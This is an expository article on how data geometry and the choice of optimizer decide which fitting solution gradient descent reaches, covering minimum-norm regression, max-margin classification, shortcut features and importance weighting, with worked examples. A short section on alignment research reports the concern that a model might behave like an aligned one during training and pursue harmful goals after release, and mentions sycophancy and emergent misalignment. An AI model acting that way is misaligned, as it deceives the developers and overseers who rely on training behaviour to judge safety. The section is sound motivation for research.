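# How the geometry of training data decides which fitting solution gradient descent selects

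## Why many different models can fit the same training data

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples that each pair an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the animal in it. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the formula's outputs match the labels. A model with more parameters than examples can usually match every label in many different ways. These solutions agree on the training set but may disagree almost everywhere else, so it matters which one training reaches. In simple cases, we know exactly which one it reaches, and this depends on the geometry of the training inputs, meaning their lengths as vectors and the angles between them.

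### Loss functions and gradient descent

A loss function measures the mismatch between outputs and labels as a single number. For numerical labels, this is usually the squared loss, (output − y)², averaged over the examples. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y · output)). The logistic loss is small when the output is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label, but it never reaches zero.

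Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A constant called the step size sets how far they move. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a gradient computed from a few randomly chosen examples. Gradient flow is the continuous-time version, the smooth curve that the steps approach as the step size shrinks to zero. Most theoretical work studies this curve, as *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes, because the tools of differential equations then apply.

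### More parameters than examples

A linear model multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. With n training examples, fitting the data exactly means solving n equations in d unknowns. If d is larger than n and no training input is a linear combination of the others, the equations have infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are. Parameters that fit every training example exactly are called an interpolating solution.

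When a linear model's input dimension d exceeds the number of training examples n, some direction v is perpendicular to every training input. Adding a multiple of v to the weights changes none of the outputs on the training set. On a new input x′, it shifts the output by that multiple of v·x′, which can be any amount if v·x′ is not zero. Solutions that fit the training data exactly are therefore guaranteed to agree on a new input only if that input is a linear combination of the training inputs.

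Take a single training pair, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. All weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it. Here are four such settings and their outputs:

| Weights | Training input (1, 2) | New input (2, 4) | New input (1, 0) | New input (1, −2) | Length of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 10 | 1 | −3 | 2.24 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 2.5 |

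The four agree on (2, 4), which is twice the training input, and on neither of the others.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer neural network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n inputs of dimension d. The same paper reports an experiment with Inception, an image network with about 1.6 million parameters, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the correct labels, and with data augmentation and weight penalties switched off, the network fitted all of the training images and got 85.75% of the test images right. With random labels, it again fitted every training image but got 9.78% of the test images right, about the rate of guessing. A network with that much capacity could presumably also fit the correct training labels together with wrong labels on the test images, and its training loss would look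 the same as that of the network trained on the correct labels alone.

### The solution that gradient descent reaches

In practice, training rarely ends at such perverse solutions, and for linear regression the form of the gradient explains why. The gradient of the squared loss on one example is 2(w·x − y)x, which is a multiple of the input x. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a linear combination of the training inputs throughout training.

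Suppose the run converges to weights ŵ that fit every example. Any other interpolating solution has the form ŵ + v, where v is perpendicular to every training input. Since ŵ is a linear combination of those inputs, v is also perpendicular to ŵ, and Pythagoras's theorem gives |ŵ + v|² = |ŵ|² + |v|². So ŵ is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the shortest parameter vector.

Nearly the same argument applies when the weights start at a nonzero point w₀. The total movement ŵ − w₀ is a combination of the training inputs, and the same use of Pythagoras shows that ŵ is the interpolating solution nearest to w₀. *Direction Matters* (2020) treats this as the general result and traces the name "minimum-norm" to the habit of starting at zero. The result predates deep learning, and *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) credits it to a 1996 work by Engl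 and colleagues.

In the worked example, gradient descent from zero with step size 0.05 moves the weights to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining error each time. The weights converge to (1, 2), the shortest vector in the table. The second input coordinate is twice the first, so it gets twice the weight. Because the output multiplies each weight by its coordinate, the second coordinate supplies 4 of the 5 units. The result therefore depends on the units of measurement. Rescaling the first coordinate so that the input becomes (10, 2) changes the weights to about (0.48, 0.10), given a small enough step size, and the first coordinate then supplies 4.8 of the 5 units.

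Starting from (4, 0) instead of zero gives a different model. The weights move only to (4.2, 0.4), which also fits the training pair, but the output on the new input (1, −2) is 3.4 instead of −3. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, never starts from zero, so it more closely resembles the case where gradient descent selects the fitting weights nearest its starting point.

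The argument above assumed that the run converges. Sutherland (2023), in *Implicit Regularization*, supplies the missing part for gradient descent with a fixed step size. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and σ its largest singular value, that is, the greatest factor by which X can stretch a vector. For any step size below n/σ² the weights converge to

ŵ = X⁺y + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to all training inputs),

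where X⁺y is the minimum-norm solution. In the worked example the bound is 0.2. The perpendicular part of the start survives training untouched, since no step ever moves in those directions.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that if gradient descent reaches a minimum, the solution it converges to does not depend on the step size or on which examples are used in each stochastic step. Adding momentum, which carries over speed from earlier steps, does not change the solution either if the weights start at zero. The proof covers every loss that has a single finite minimum for each example, such as the squared loss. The logistic loss has no finite minimum, so when a linear classifier can separate the data, the solution is described in terms of margins and support vectors instead.

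Researchers call this kind of selection implicit bias, meaning a training algorithm's tendency to reach some fitting solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty. Another name is implicit regularization, which Sutherland uses partly because "bias" suggests something bad when the effect is often helpful. An explicit penalty can also lead to the same minimum-norm solution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that when a small multiple of |w|² is added to the squared loss, the minimizer converges to that solution as the multiple shrinks to zero.

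Gradient descent started from zero ends at ŵ = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, where the coefficients α solve XXᵀα = y. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot products between pairs of training inputs. The output on a new input x′ is the sum of the terms αᵢ(xᵢ·x′). The geometry of the data therefore affects the prediction through dot products, and anyone who has the labels, XXᵀ and the dot products with x′ can compute the prediction without running the training.

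### What else the answer depends on

Data geometry alone does not determine which solution is selected, even for a model whose output is linear in the input. Zhao considers a model that stores each weight as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and runs gradient flow on uᵢ. The loss as a function of w is the same as before, but by the chain rule each weight now moves at a speed proportional to its current value, so weights near zero hardly move. If the flow starts from tiny equal values and reaches zero error, it ends close to the nonnegative interpolating solution with the smallest sum of weights. In the worked example, that solution is (0, 2.5), which ignores the first coordinate. Any claim that a property of the data predicts the selected solution must therefore specify the model and the algorithm.

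The step size can also affect which solution is selected. Diagonal linear networks extend the squared-weight construction by making each weight a product of several trained numbers. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* describes the solution selected in these networks with an optimization problem that contains the starting point plus a correction that depends on the step size and the entire path of the run. Results for gradient flow therefore only approximate real training runs. In networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, the minimum-norm rule need not hold exactly even for the squared loss.

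A small parameter norm does not guarantee good predictions either. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* tests this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A minimum-norm fit, computed from the raw pixels with a kernel in place of plain dot products, had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 while the error fell by half. The two norms belong to different representations, so comparing them is not quite a fair test of the theory, which only ranks solutions within one representation. But the result means the choice of representation can matter more than the ranking.

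### Intended and shortcut features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment about photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures, and most of the camels are in deserts. A network trained on these photographs learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on cows on a sandy beach. The intended feature is the property of the input that the trainer wants the model to use, here the shape of the animal. The shortcut feature is another property that correlates with the label in training but may not do so later, here the background.

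Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, review real cases in which models fit their training data with an unintended rule, including image classifiers that labeled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They also built a simple example, with training images that showed stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. A model could fit these images by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Ordinary testing would have missed this, because a test set drawn at random from the same source has the same link between shape and location. The trainer expects the network to use shape, but Geirhos and colleagues stress that nothing in the training data marks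 shape as the intended solution.

The same thing can happen in the worked example if the first coordinate stands for shape, the second stands for background, and a positive output means cow. The training input (1, 2) is then a cow on grass, and (1, −2) is a cow on sand. The minimum-norm weights (1, 2) give the cow on sand an output of −3, so the model classifies it as a camel. This happens only because the background coordinate is larger than the shape coordinate. If the cow on sand is added to the training set, also with label 5, the only weights that fit both examples are (5, 0), which ignore the background.

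When the inputs have more coordinates, one exception constrains the solution much less. Suppose the photograph of the cow on sand also contains a fence post, and a third coordinate records it, so that the training inputs are (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 3). The minimum-norm solution is now about (2.05, 1.48, 1.97). It fits both examples, but it relies mostly on the fence-post coordinate to fit the exception. A new cow on sand with no fence post gets an output of −0.9, so the model again classifies it as a camel.

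Shape predicted every label correctly in all of these toy datasets, so the failure does not come from a weak intended feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, likewise ask why classifiers in real image tasks use the background when the shape alone would be enough. More generally, the question is which measurable properties of the training data determine whether a model uses the intended feature or the shortcut. The toy calculations suggest candidates such as the relative size of the two features, the number of exceptions, and how easily the model can fit an exception by its incidental details. Another approach uses information about where the data came from. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the varying rate is a sign that grass is not part of what makes a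 cow. Arjovsky and colleagues build their method on such differences, but it needs data divided by source, and most datasets are not divided this way.

### Why alignment researchers ask

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that its main techniques, from fine-tuning on chosen examples to training on human preference judgments, work by shaping the training data. They argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in different ways, and that standard tests are therefore not enough to assure safety.

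*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises the same concern. It notes that infinitely many functions match any training set but differ elsewhere, and it attributes the choice among them to the biases of the optimizer, the architecture and other parts of the training setup. Some of those biases favor concepts that carry over to new situations, while others favor fragile rules of thumb or sycophancy. In the worst case, a model would behave exactly like an aligned one during training and pursue harmful goals after release. The agenda's suggested reading includes work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make its behavior broadly harmful.

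AISI wants to be able to predict when including a given body of text in the training data will reliably produce a given behavior. It complains that most current accounts of failures are "post-hoc stories", and it asks for the simplest toy settings in which a failure is the most probable outcome of training. Linear regression with a shortcut coordinate is about the simplest such setting. It is very different from a language model, though, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) observes that much of the existing theory concerns tasks, models and algorithms quite unlike the ones practitioners use.

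## Separable data: margins, support vectors and convex hulls

In linear regression, gradient descent has finite weights to converge to, but in classification with the logistic loss it often has none. This happens when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane puts the two classes on opposite sides. If weights w classify every example correctly, then 2w gives each example a larger output of the correct sign, and so a lower loss. The weights therefore keep growing as long as training continues.

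The predicted class depends only on the sign of w·x, so it depends on the direction of w but not its length. Usually, infinitely many directions separate the same data. The direction that gradient descent approaches depends only on the few examples closest to the decision boundary.

Multiplying each input x by its label y gives z = y·x, which is x for class +1 and −x for class −1. The weights w classify an example correctly when w·z is positive, and the example's distance from the boundary is then w·z/|w|. This distance is the example's margin, and the margin of a dataset is that of its closest example. The max-margin classifier makes the dataset's margin as large as possible. Its weights point along ŵ, the shortest vector with ŵ·z ≥ 1 for every example. The support vectors are the examples with ŵ·z exactly 1, and the dataset's largest possible margin is 1/|ŵ|.

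### What gradient descent converges to

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that on linearly separable data the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t),

where the remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. "Almost all" means with probability one if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. In the exceptional cases r(t) grows at most like log log t. Either way ŵ log t eventually dwarfs the remainder, so the direction of w(t) tends to that of ŵ.

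The theorem covers any smooth loss that decreases to zero with an exponential tail, including the logistic loss. The step size must be below a bound, which is 8/σ² for the logistic loss summed over the examples, where σ is again the largest singular value of the data matrix. The weights can start anywhere. The starting point affects only the remainder, whereas in regression it permanently affects the solution. Soudry and colleagues prove a similar theorem for more than two classes.

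ŵ is still related to the minimum-norm solution of regression. Sutherland (2024), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, points out that ŵ is the shortest vector for which the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·output), is zero. Gradient descent on the logistic loss thus finds the direction of the minimum-norm solution for the hinge loss.

### Why only the closest examples matter in the end

The proof begins by showing that the weights must grow without limit. If w* is any vector that separates the data, its dot product with the gradient is a sum of terms ℓ′(w·z)(w*·z), where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. Every term is negative because the loss slopes downward everywhere and w*·z is positive, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent on a smooth loss, with small enough steps, drives the gradient toward zero, which can only happen if w·z goes to infinity on every example.

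Now suppose that the direction of the weights settles at some unit vector v. When outputs are large, the slope of the logistic loss is close to −exp(−w·z), so each example adds roughly exp(−|w| v·z) z to the update. Sutherland compares the contributions of two examples i and j, whose sizes have the ratio

(|zᵢ|/|zⱼ|) · exp(−|w| (v·zᵢ − v·zⱼ)).

If example i has the larger margin, this ratio goes to zero as the weights grow, so eventually almost all the movement comes from the examples with the smallest margin. Because the total movement is infinite, the starting point and the early updates don't affect the direction, and v must be a combination of these examples with nonnegative coefficients.

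Let w be v rescaled so that the closest examples have output 1. Then every output is at least 1, and w = Σαᵢzᵢ with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and αᵢ = 0 wherever the output is greater than 1. These are the KKT (first-order optimality) conditions for minimizing |w|² subject to w·z ≥ 1 on every example. Since this problem is convex, only its solution ŵ satisfies them, so w = ŵ and v points in the same direction as ŵ.

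The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If the support vectors have output g, the gradient is proportional to exp(−g), so g grows at a rate proportional to exp(−g). Solving for g gives log t plus a constant.

This sketch assumed that the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues avoid the assumption by substituting ŵ log t + r(t) into the update rule. The growth of the first term cancels the leading part of the gradient. Outside the exceptional datasets, the remainder changes the length of r(t) by at most a constant times t^(−ν) per step, with ν greater than 1, so the changes have a finite sum.

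### A small example and the speed of convergence

Take three signed inputs, (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). The max-margin vector is ŵ = (0.5, 1), which gives them outputs of 1, 1 and 4.5, so the first two are the support vectors. With the exponential loss exp(−w·z), which has the same tail as the logistic loss, gradient flow from zero has a simple formula if we leave out (3, 3):

w₁ = ½ log(1 + 4t), w₂ = log(1 + t).

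| Time t | Loss | Weights | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | (1.86, 2.40) | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | (4.15, 6.91) | 0.60 |
| 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | (7.60, 13.82) | 0.55 |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | (14.51, 27.63) | 0.53 |
| limit | 0 | infinite | 0.50 |

Leaving out (3, 3) makes little difference. At time 1,000 the factor exp(−w·z) is about 10⁻³ for (0, 1) but 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for (3, 3), so even a thousand copies of (3, 3) would add almost nothing to the gradient.

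The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so squaring the training time only halves that error. Soudry and colleagues prove that these rates hold in general and are essentially the best possible for gradient descent with a fixed step size. The classifier can therefore keep changing long after it classifies every training example correctly and the loss is almost zero.

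The growing weights can also raise the loss on validation data, the examples held back to monitor training. If the max-margin classifier gets a validation example wrong, the model's output on that example grows with log t, and so does the loss. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. But the error had already fallen to 9.1% by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of the training images. The experiment therefore illustrates the rising loss well, but it is only weak evidence that margins kept improving the predictions after the network had fitted all the training images.

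The max-margin result also depends on the tail of the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends it to losses whose slope shrinks faster than any power of the output, if the weights and gradients converge in direction. The result fails for polynomial tails because the relative contribution of examples farther from the boundary doesn't vanish. If the slope shrinks like 1/u², an example with 4.5 times the margin of a support vector contributes about a twentieth as much, however long training lasts, so a thousand copies of it would have a large effect.

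Nacson and colleagues find that, among the loss tails they analyze, exponential ones give the fastest convergence at a fixed step size. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient compensates for the vanishing gradients and improves the bound on the margin error from 1/log t to (log t)/√t.

### The convex hull picture

For a linear model without a bias term, the max-margin direction points from the origin to the nearest point of the convex hull of the signed inputs, and the margin is the distance to that point. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages.

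To prove this, let p be any point of the hull and u any unit vector. The smallest of the outputs u·z is at most their weighted average u·p, which is at most |p|. So no classifier has a margin larger than the distance from the origin to any hull point. Now let p be the nearest hull point. If some example had z·p < |p|², moving a little from p toward z would give a hull point closer to the origin, which is impossible. Every example therefore has z·p ≥ |p|², and the unit vector p/|p| has a margin of |p|, the largest possible.

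In the example, the hull is the triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). Its nearest point to the origin is (0.4, 0.8), a fifth of the way from (0, 1) to (2, 0). The margin is this point's distance from the origin, about 0.89. Dividing the point by the square of that distance, 0.8, gives ŵ = (0.5, 1) as before.

Deleting (3, 3) would not move the nearest point, because (3, 3) is on the far side of the triangle. Adding a thousand copies of it would not move the nearest point either, because copies do not enlarge the hull. But a single new example can have a large effect if it is in the right place. The signed input (1, 0.1) has an output of 0.6 under ŵ, so it lies closer to the boundary than the existing support vectors. Adding it moves the nearest hull point to about (0.50, 0.55) and turns the direction from (0.45, 0.89) to (0.67, 0.74). The margin shrinks to 0.74, and (2, 0) is no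 longer a support vector.

Soudry and colleagues prove that almost every dataset has at most d support vectors, where d is the input dimension. With thousands of examples in ten dimensions, nearly all of them could be removed without changing the limit. If d is larger than the number of examples, the bound is trivial because every example could be a support vector. If the hull contains the origin, no linear model without a bias separates the data, so the theorem does not apply.

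With a bias term b, the output is w·x + b and the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin. The usual picture then has two convex hulls, one for each class's inputs. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* shows that finding the maximum margin is equivalent to finding the closest pair of points, one in each hull. (SVM stands for support vector machine, a method that computes max-margin classifiers directly.) *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* notes that the boundary perpendicularly bisects the segment between these two points.

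Gradient descent does not quite find this boundary. The common way to add a bias is to append a constant 1 to every input and treat b as one more weight. Soudry and colleagues warn that training then minimizes |w|² + b² instead of |w|². For example, if the inputs have a single coordinate, with one positive example at 1 and one negative example at −5, the usual max-margin boundary is halfway between them, at −2. Minimizing w² + b² gives w = b = 0.5, which puts the boundary at −1. Appending a larger constant weakens the penalty on b and moves the result toward the two-hull solution.

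A large margin limits how often the classifier can be wrong on new data. For m training inputs of length at most R and a margin of γ, Sutherland proves a bound on the error rate whose main term is 4R/(γ√m). The bound assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it does not apply once a shortcut feature stops correlating with the label.

### Why duplicating or reweighting examples stops working

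A common remedy for unbalanced data is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a factor, for instance to make a rare group count more. Giving an example a weight of 1,000 has the same effect on the loss as adding 999 copies of it. Copies do not change the convex hull, so on separable data the weighting does not change the limiting direction, even if the heavily weighted example is a support vector.

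The weights affect only the remainder r(t). If a support vector has weight c, its output shifts by about log c, or 6.9 for a weight of 1,000, while the term ŵ log t keeps growing. But the shift can take a very long time to become negligible. In the example, a weight of 1,000 on (2, 0) changes the formula to w₁ = ½ log(1 + 4000t). The ratio w₁/w₂ is then 0.80 at time 10⁶, compared with 0.55 without the weight. It is still 0.65 at time 10¹² and reaches 0.55 only at about 10³⁶.

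The best-known experiments on importance weighting came after the theory. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks of several architectures on several datasets, with class weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but the effect faded, and after enough epochs the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this based on the implicit bias of gradient descent and on margins.

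The linear calculation predicts that the effect will fade, but not that it will do so within an ordinary training run. The difference may be partly because Byrd and Lipton looked at how the networks classified points, and most classifications can stop changing well before the direction of the weights does. Unlike a linear model, networks can also change their internal features during training.

Anything that keeps the weights finite can restore the effect of importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of |w|² to the loss, restored some of it, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The penalty stops the outputs from growing, so examples far from the boundary still contribute noticeably to the gradient, and multiplying their contribution by 256 makes a difference. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the solution turns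 back toward the max-margin direction. Byrd and Lipton point out the awkward result that the effect of the importance weights depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, also partly restores the effect. Early stopping helps too, because it stops the weights from growing further.

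Someone choosing training data can therefore change the classifier more reliably by adding examples in new positions than by copying existing ones. Adding one example at (1, 0.1) turned it by 15 degrees, while copying existing examples any number of times does not change the direction it converges to.

### How the optimizer changes the margin

So far, "closest" has meant closest in Euclidean distance. This comes from gradient descent, not from the data, because gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given Euclidean length. Steepest descent generalizes this to any norm, which is a way of measuring the length of a step. With the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, steepest descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient and is called coordinate descent. With the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any coordinate,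 it moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* proves that on separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm reaches the maximum margin for that norm. The step sizes must be bounded, and the starting point again has no effect on the limiting margin. With the squared loss, by contrast, steepest descent in a general norm need not reach the solution with the smallest norm, even with infinitesimal steps. The L1 case covers AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

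The cow on grass from the regression example shows how much the norm can matter. Its input was (1, 2), with shape first and background second. Here it is the only training example, with label +1 for cow, and the test input for each classifier is a cow in front of pale sand, (1, −0.75).

| Method | Norm | Limiting direction | Output on (1, −0.75) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L2 | (1, 2) | −0.5 | camel |
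| Coordinate descent | L1 | (0, 1) | −0.75 | camel |
| Sign descent | L∞ | (1, 1) | 0.25 | cow |

Most people train large networks with Adam or a variant of it instead of these methods in pure form. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant ε. If the gradients change slowly, the result is close to the sign of the gradient, so Adam should behave like sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) confirms this for linear logistic regression by proving that Adam reaches the maximum L∞ margin, given suitable decreasing step sizes and with ε left out.

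Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had concluded instead that Adam maximizes the ordinary L2 margin. Their analysis kept ε, the small constant added to the denominator of Adam's update. On separable data the gradients shrink toward zero, so any fixed ε eventually dominates the denominator, and Adam turns into gradient descent with a very large step size.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show how the L∞ and L2 results can both hold for the same run. They study Adam on the full dataset with step sizes that shrink like t^(−a). For a between 1/3 and 1, the updates start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε). By then the weight vector is already long and points close to the L∞ solution, and its length grows only logarithmically from there. Turning it most of the way to the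 L2 solution takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. In experiments with 64 examples in 128 dimensions and ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap in L2 margin remained after the updates had become gradient-like. The L2 result describes the limit, but the L∞ result is often the better guide to Adam at realistic training lengths.

Batch size can also change which classifier an optimizer converges to. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) construct datasets on which Adam without ε converges to the L2 max-margin classifier when it uses one example per step. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, converges to the L∞ max-margin classifier at every batch size.

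The learning rate schedule also affects which classifier Adam selects, especially in deeper models. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extended the L∞ result for Adam from linear models to a class of smooth networks, for step sizes that decay fast enough. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analyzed step sizes that decay more slowly, again without ε. They prove that Adam with a constant step size does not maximize the margin in any fixed norm for deep linear networks with more than two layers. Its running average of squared gradients keeps a permanent trace of the large early gradients, so each weight ends up with its own step size, and different starting points lead to different classifiers. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* had found that the solution reached by AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, similarly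 depends on the starting point.

AdamW, the variant of Adam that is standard for language models, also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so they do not grow forever. According to a 2024 result by Xie and Li that Gronich and Vardi summarize, if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the L∞ norm. This problem approaches a max-margin problem as the limit is relaxed. Keeping the weights bounded somewhat weakens the argument against importance weighting, because every example keeps some share of the gradient and copies of an example can have a lasting effect.

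Muon is a newer optimizer for large language models that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors and sets all the singular values to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that it reaches the maximum margin in that norm. If the only signed input is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the ideal Muon solution has equal diagonal entries, whereas gradient descent keeps the ratio of 2 to 1.

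Real implementations approximate this step with a few rounds of a polynomial formula and add a small ε to avoid dividing by zero. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that both details change the limit for linear classifiers. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the whole update is nearly proportional to the gradient, and the errors in this approximation have a finite sum. Practical Muon therefore ends at the same max-margin classifier as gradient descent, not the spectral one. Removing ε is not enough to recover the spectral classifier, because with a fixed number of rounds the limit can differ from both classifiers. With one choice of polynomial, letting the number of rounds grow logarithmically during training restores the spectral margin.

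This result may have limited relevance to actual training runs. For the logistic loss, the theorem without momentum requires a step size proportional to ε, which is less than 10⁻⁹ with the default settings and inputs of length 1. The condition for the exponential loss is much milder, but training may still take very many steps to approach the limit, as it does with Adam.

None of these results shows that one optimizer is better in general at using the intended feature, and *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) also cautions that implicit bias alone does not show which optimizer generalizes better. Sign descent did better in the table only because the background coordinate was larger than the shape coordinate. If the training input is (2, 1) instead, gradient descent relies more on shape than sign descent does. Gradient descent then correctly classifies a cow with a faint outline on sand,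 (0.75, −1), while sign descent misclassifies it as a camel.

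## From inseparable data to data in very high dimension

The max-margin theorem applies only if some hyperplane separates the classes, and real classes often overlap. Whether such a hyperplane exists depends largely on how the input dimension d compares with the number of examples n. As d grows, the selected linear classifier changes from one with finite weights to one that depends on a few support vectors, and then to one that depends on every training example.

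### Overlapping classes

Suppose every weight vector that classifies one training example correctly misclassifies another. Scaling up the weights then eventually raises the logistic loss, because the loss on a misclassified example grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model's output. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights, and gradient descent converges to it much as it does in regression. Because the weights stay finite, duplicating training examples or giving them importance weights permanently changes the solution.

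Many datasets fall between this case and full separability. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, prove that every dataset splits in exactly one way into a separable part and a remainder. An example with signed input z belongs to the separable part if some weight vector w gives it a positive output w·z without giving any other example a negative one. Summing one such vector for each of these examples gives a single vector that classifies the whole separable part correctly and has output zero on the remainder. Any vector that classifies one example in the remainder correctly misclassifies another. In the convex hull picture, the remainder consists of the examples that can appear with positive weight in a weighted average equal to zero.

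The weights converge to the finite minimizer v̄ of the remainder's loss within the subspace spanned by the remainder. Perpendicular to that subspace, they grow like log t along ū, the max-margin direction for the separable part after projection. The weights therefore approach the ray v̄ + rū, where r keeps growing. Ji and Telgarsky prove this for gradient descent that starts at zero, with inputs of length at most 1 and step sizes that shrink like 1/√t. Their bound on the squared error is of order (log t)²/√t for the offset v̄, but it shrinks more slowly for the direction, at order (log log t)/log t.

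Training on one clear photograph of a cow on grass, with signed input (1, 2) for shape and background, gives the direction (1, 2). Suppose the data also include four photographs too blurred to show any shape, three with signed input (0, 1) and one with (0, −1). These four conflict, so they form the remainder. Minimizing 3 log(1 + exp(−v)) + log(1 + exp(v)) gives a background weight of log 3, or about 1.10. The part of the clear photograph's input perpendicular to the background axis is (1, 0), so the weights approach (r, 1.10) with r growing without bound, and the limiting direction has no background component.

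If there are thirty blurred photographs with signed input (0, 1) instead of three, the offset rises to log 30, about 3.40. The limiting direction stays the same, but the offset can affect predictions for a long time. The classifier classifies a new cow on sand, (1, −2), correctly only once r exceeds twice the offset. Under gradient flow on the summed loss, this takes roughly 80 units of time with three blurred photographs and roughly 800,000 with thirty.

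### When random data become separable

Adding input coordinates makes it more likely that a hyperplane can separate the classes. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many coordinates are enough. For n examples with d coordinates each, Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) summarize his result as a threshold at d = n/2 in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*. If every set of d inputs is linearly independent and fair coin tosses decide the labels, the probability that a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes equals the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than d heads. For 100 examples, this is about 2% at d = 40, exactly 50% at d = 50 and about 98% at d = 60.

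The labels in this calculation do not depend on the inputs, so separability in high dimension is not evidence that any feature predicts the label. When the labels follow a feature, the data can be separable in far fewer dimensions.

Separable data with many more examples than dimensions have few support vectors. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2022) cites a calculation by Buhot and Gordon for Gaussian inputs with linearly separable labels. When the number of examples n is much larger than the dimension d, the max-margin classifier has about 0.95d support vectors, or about 95 for 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions. By the same calculation, almost every example is a support vector when d is much larger than n. At d = 10n, only about 0.2% of the examples are not.

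### When every example is a support vector

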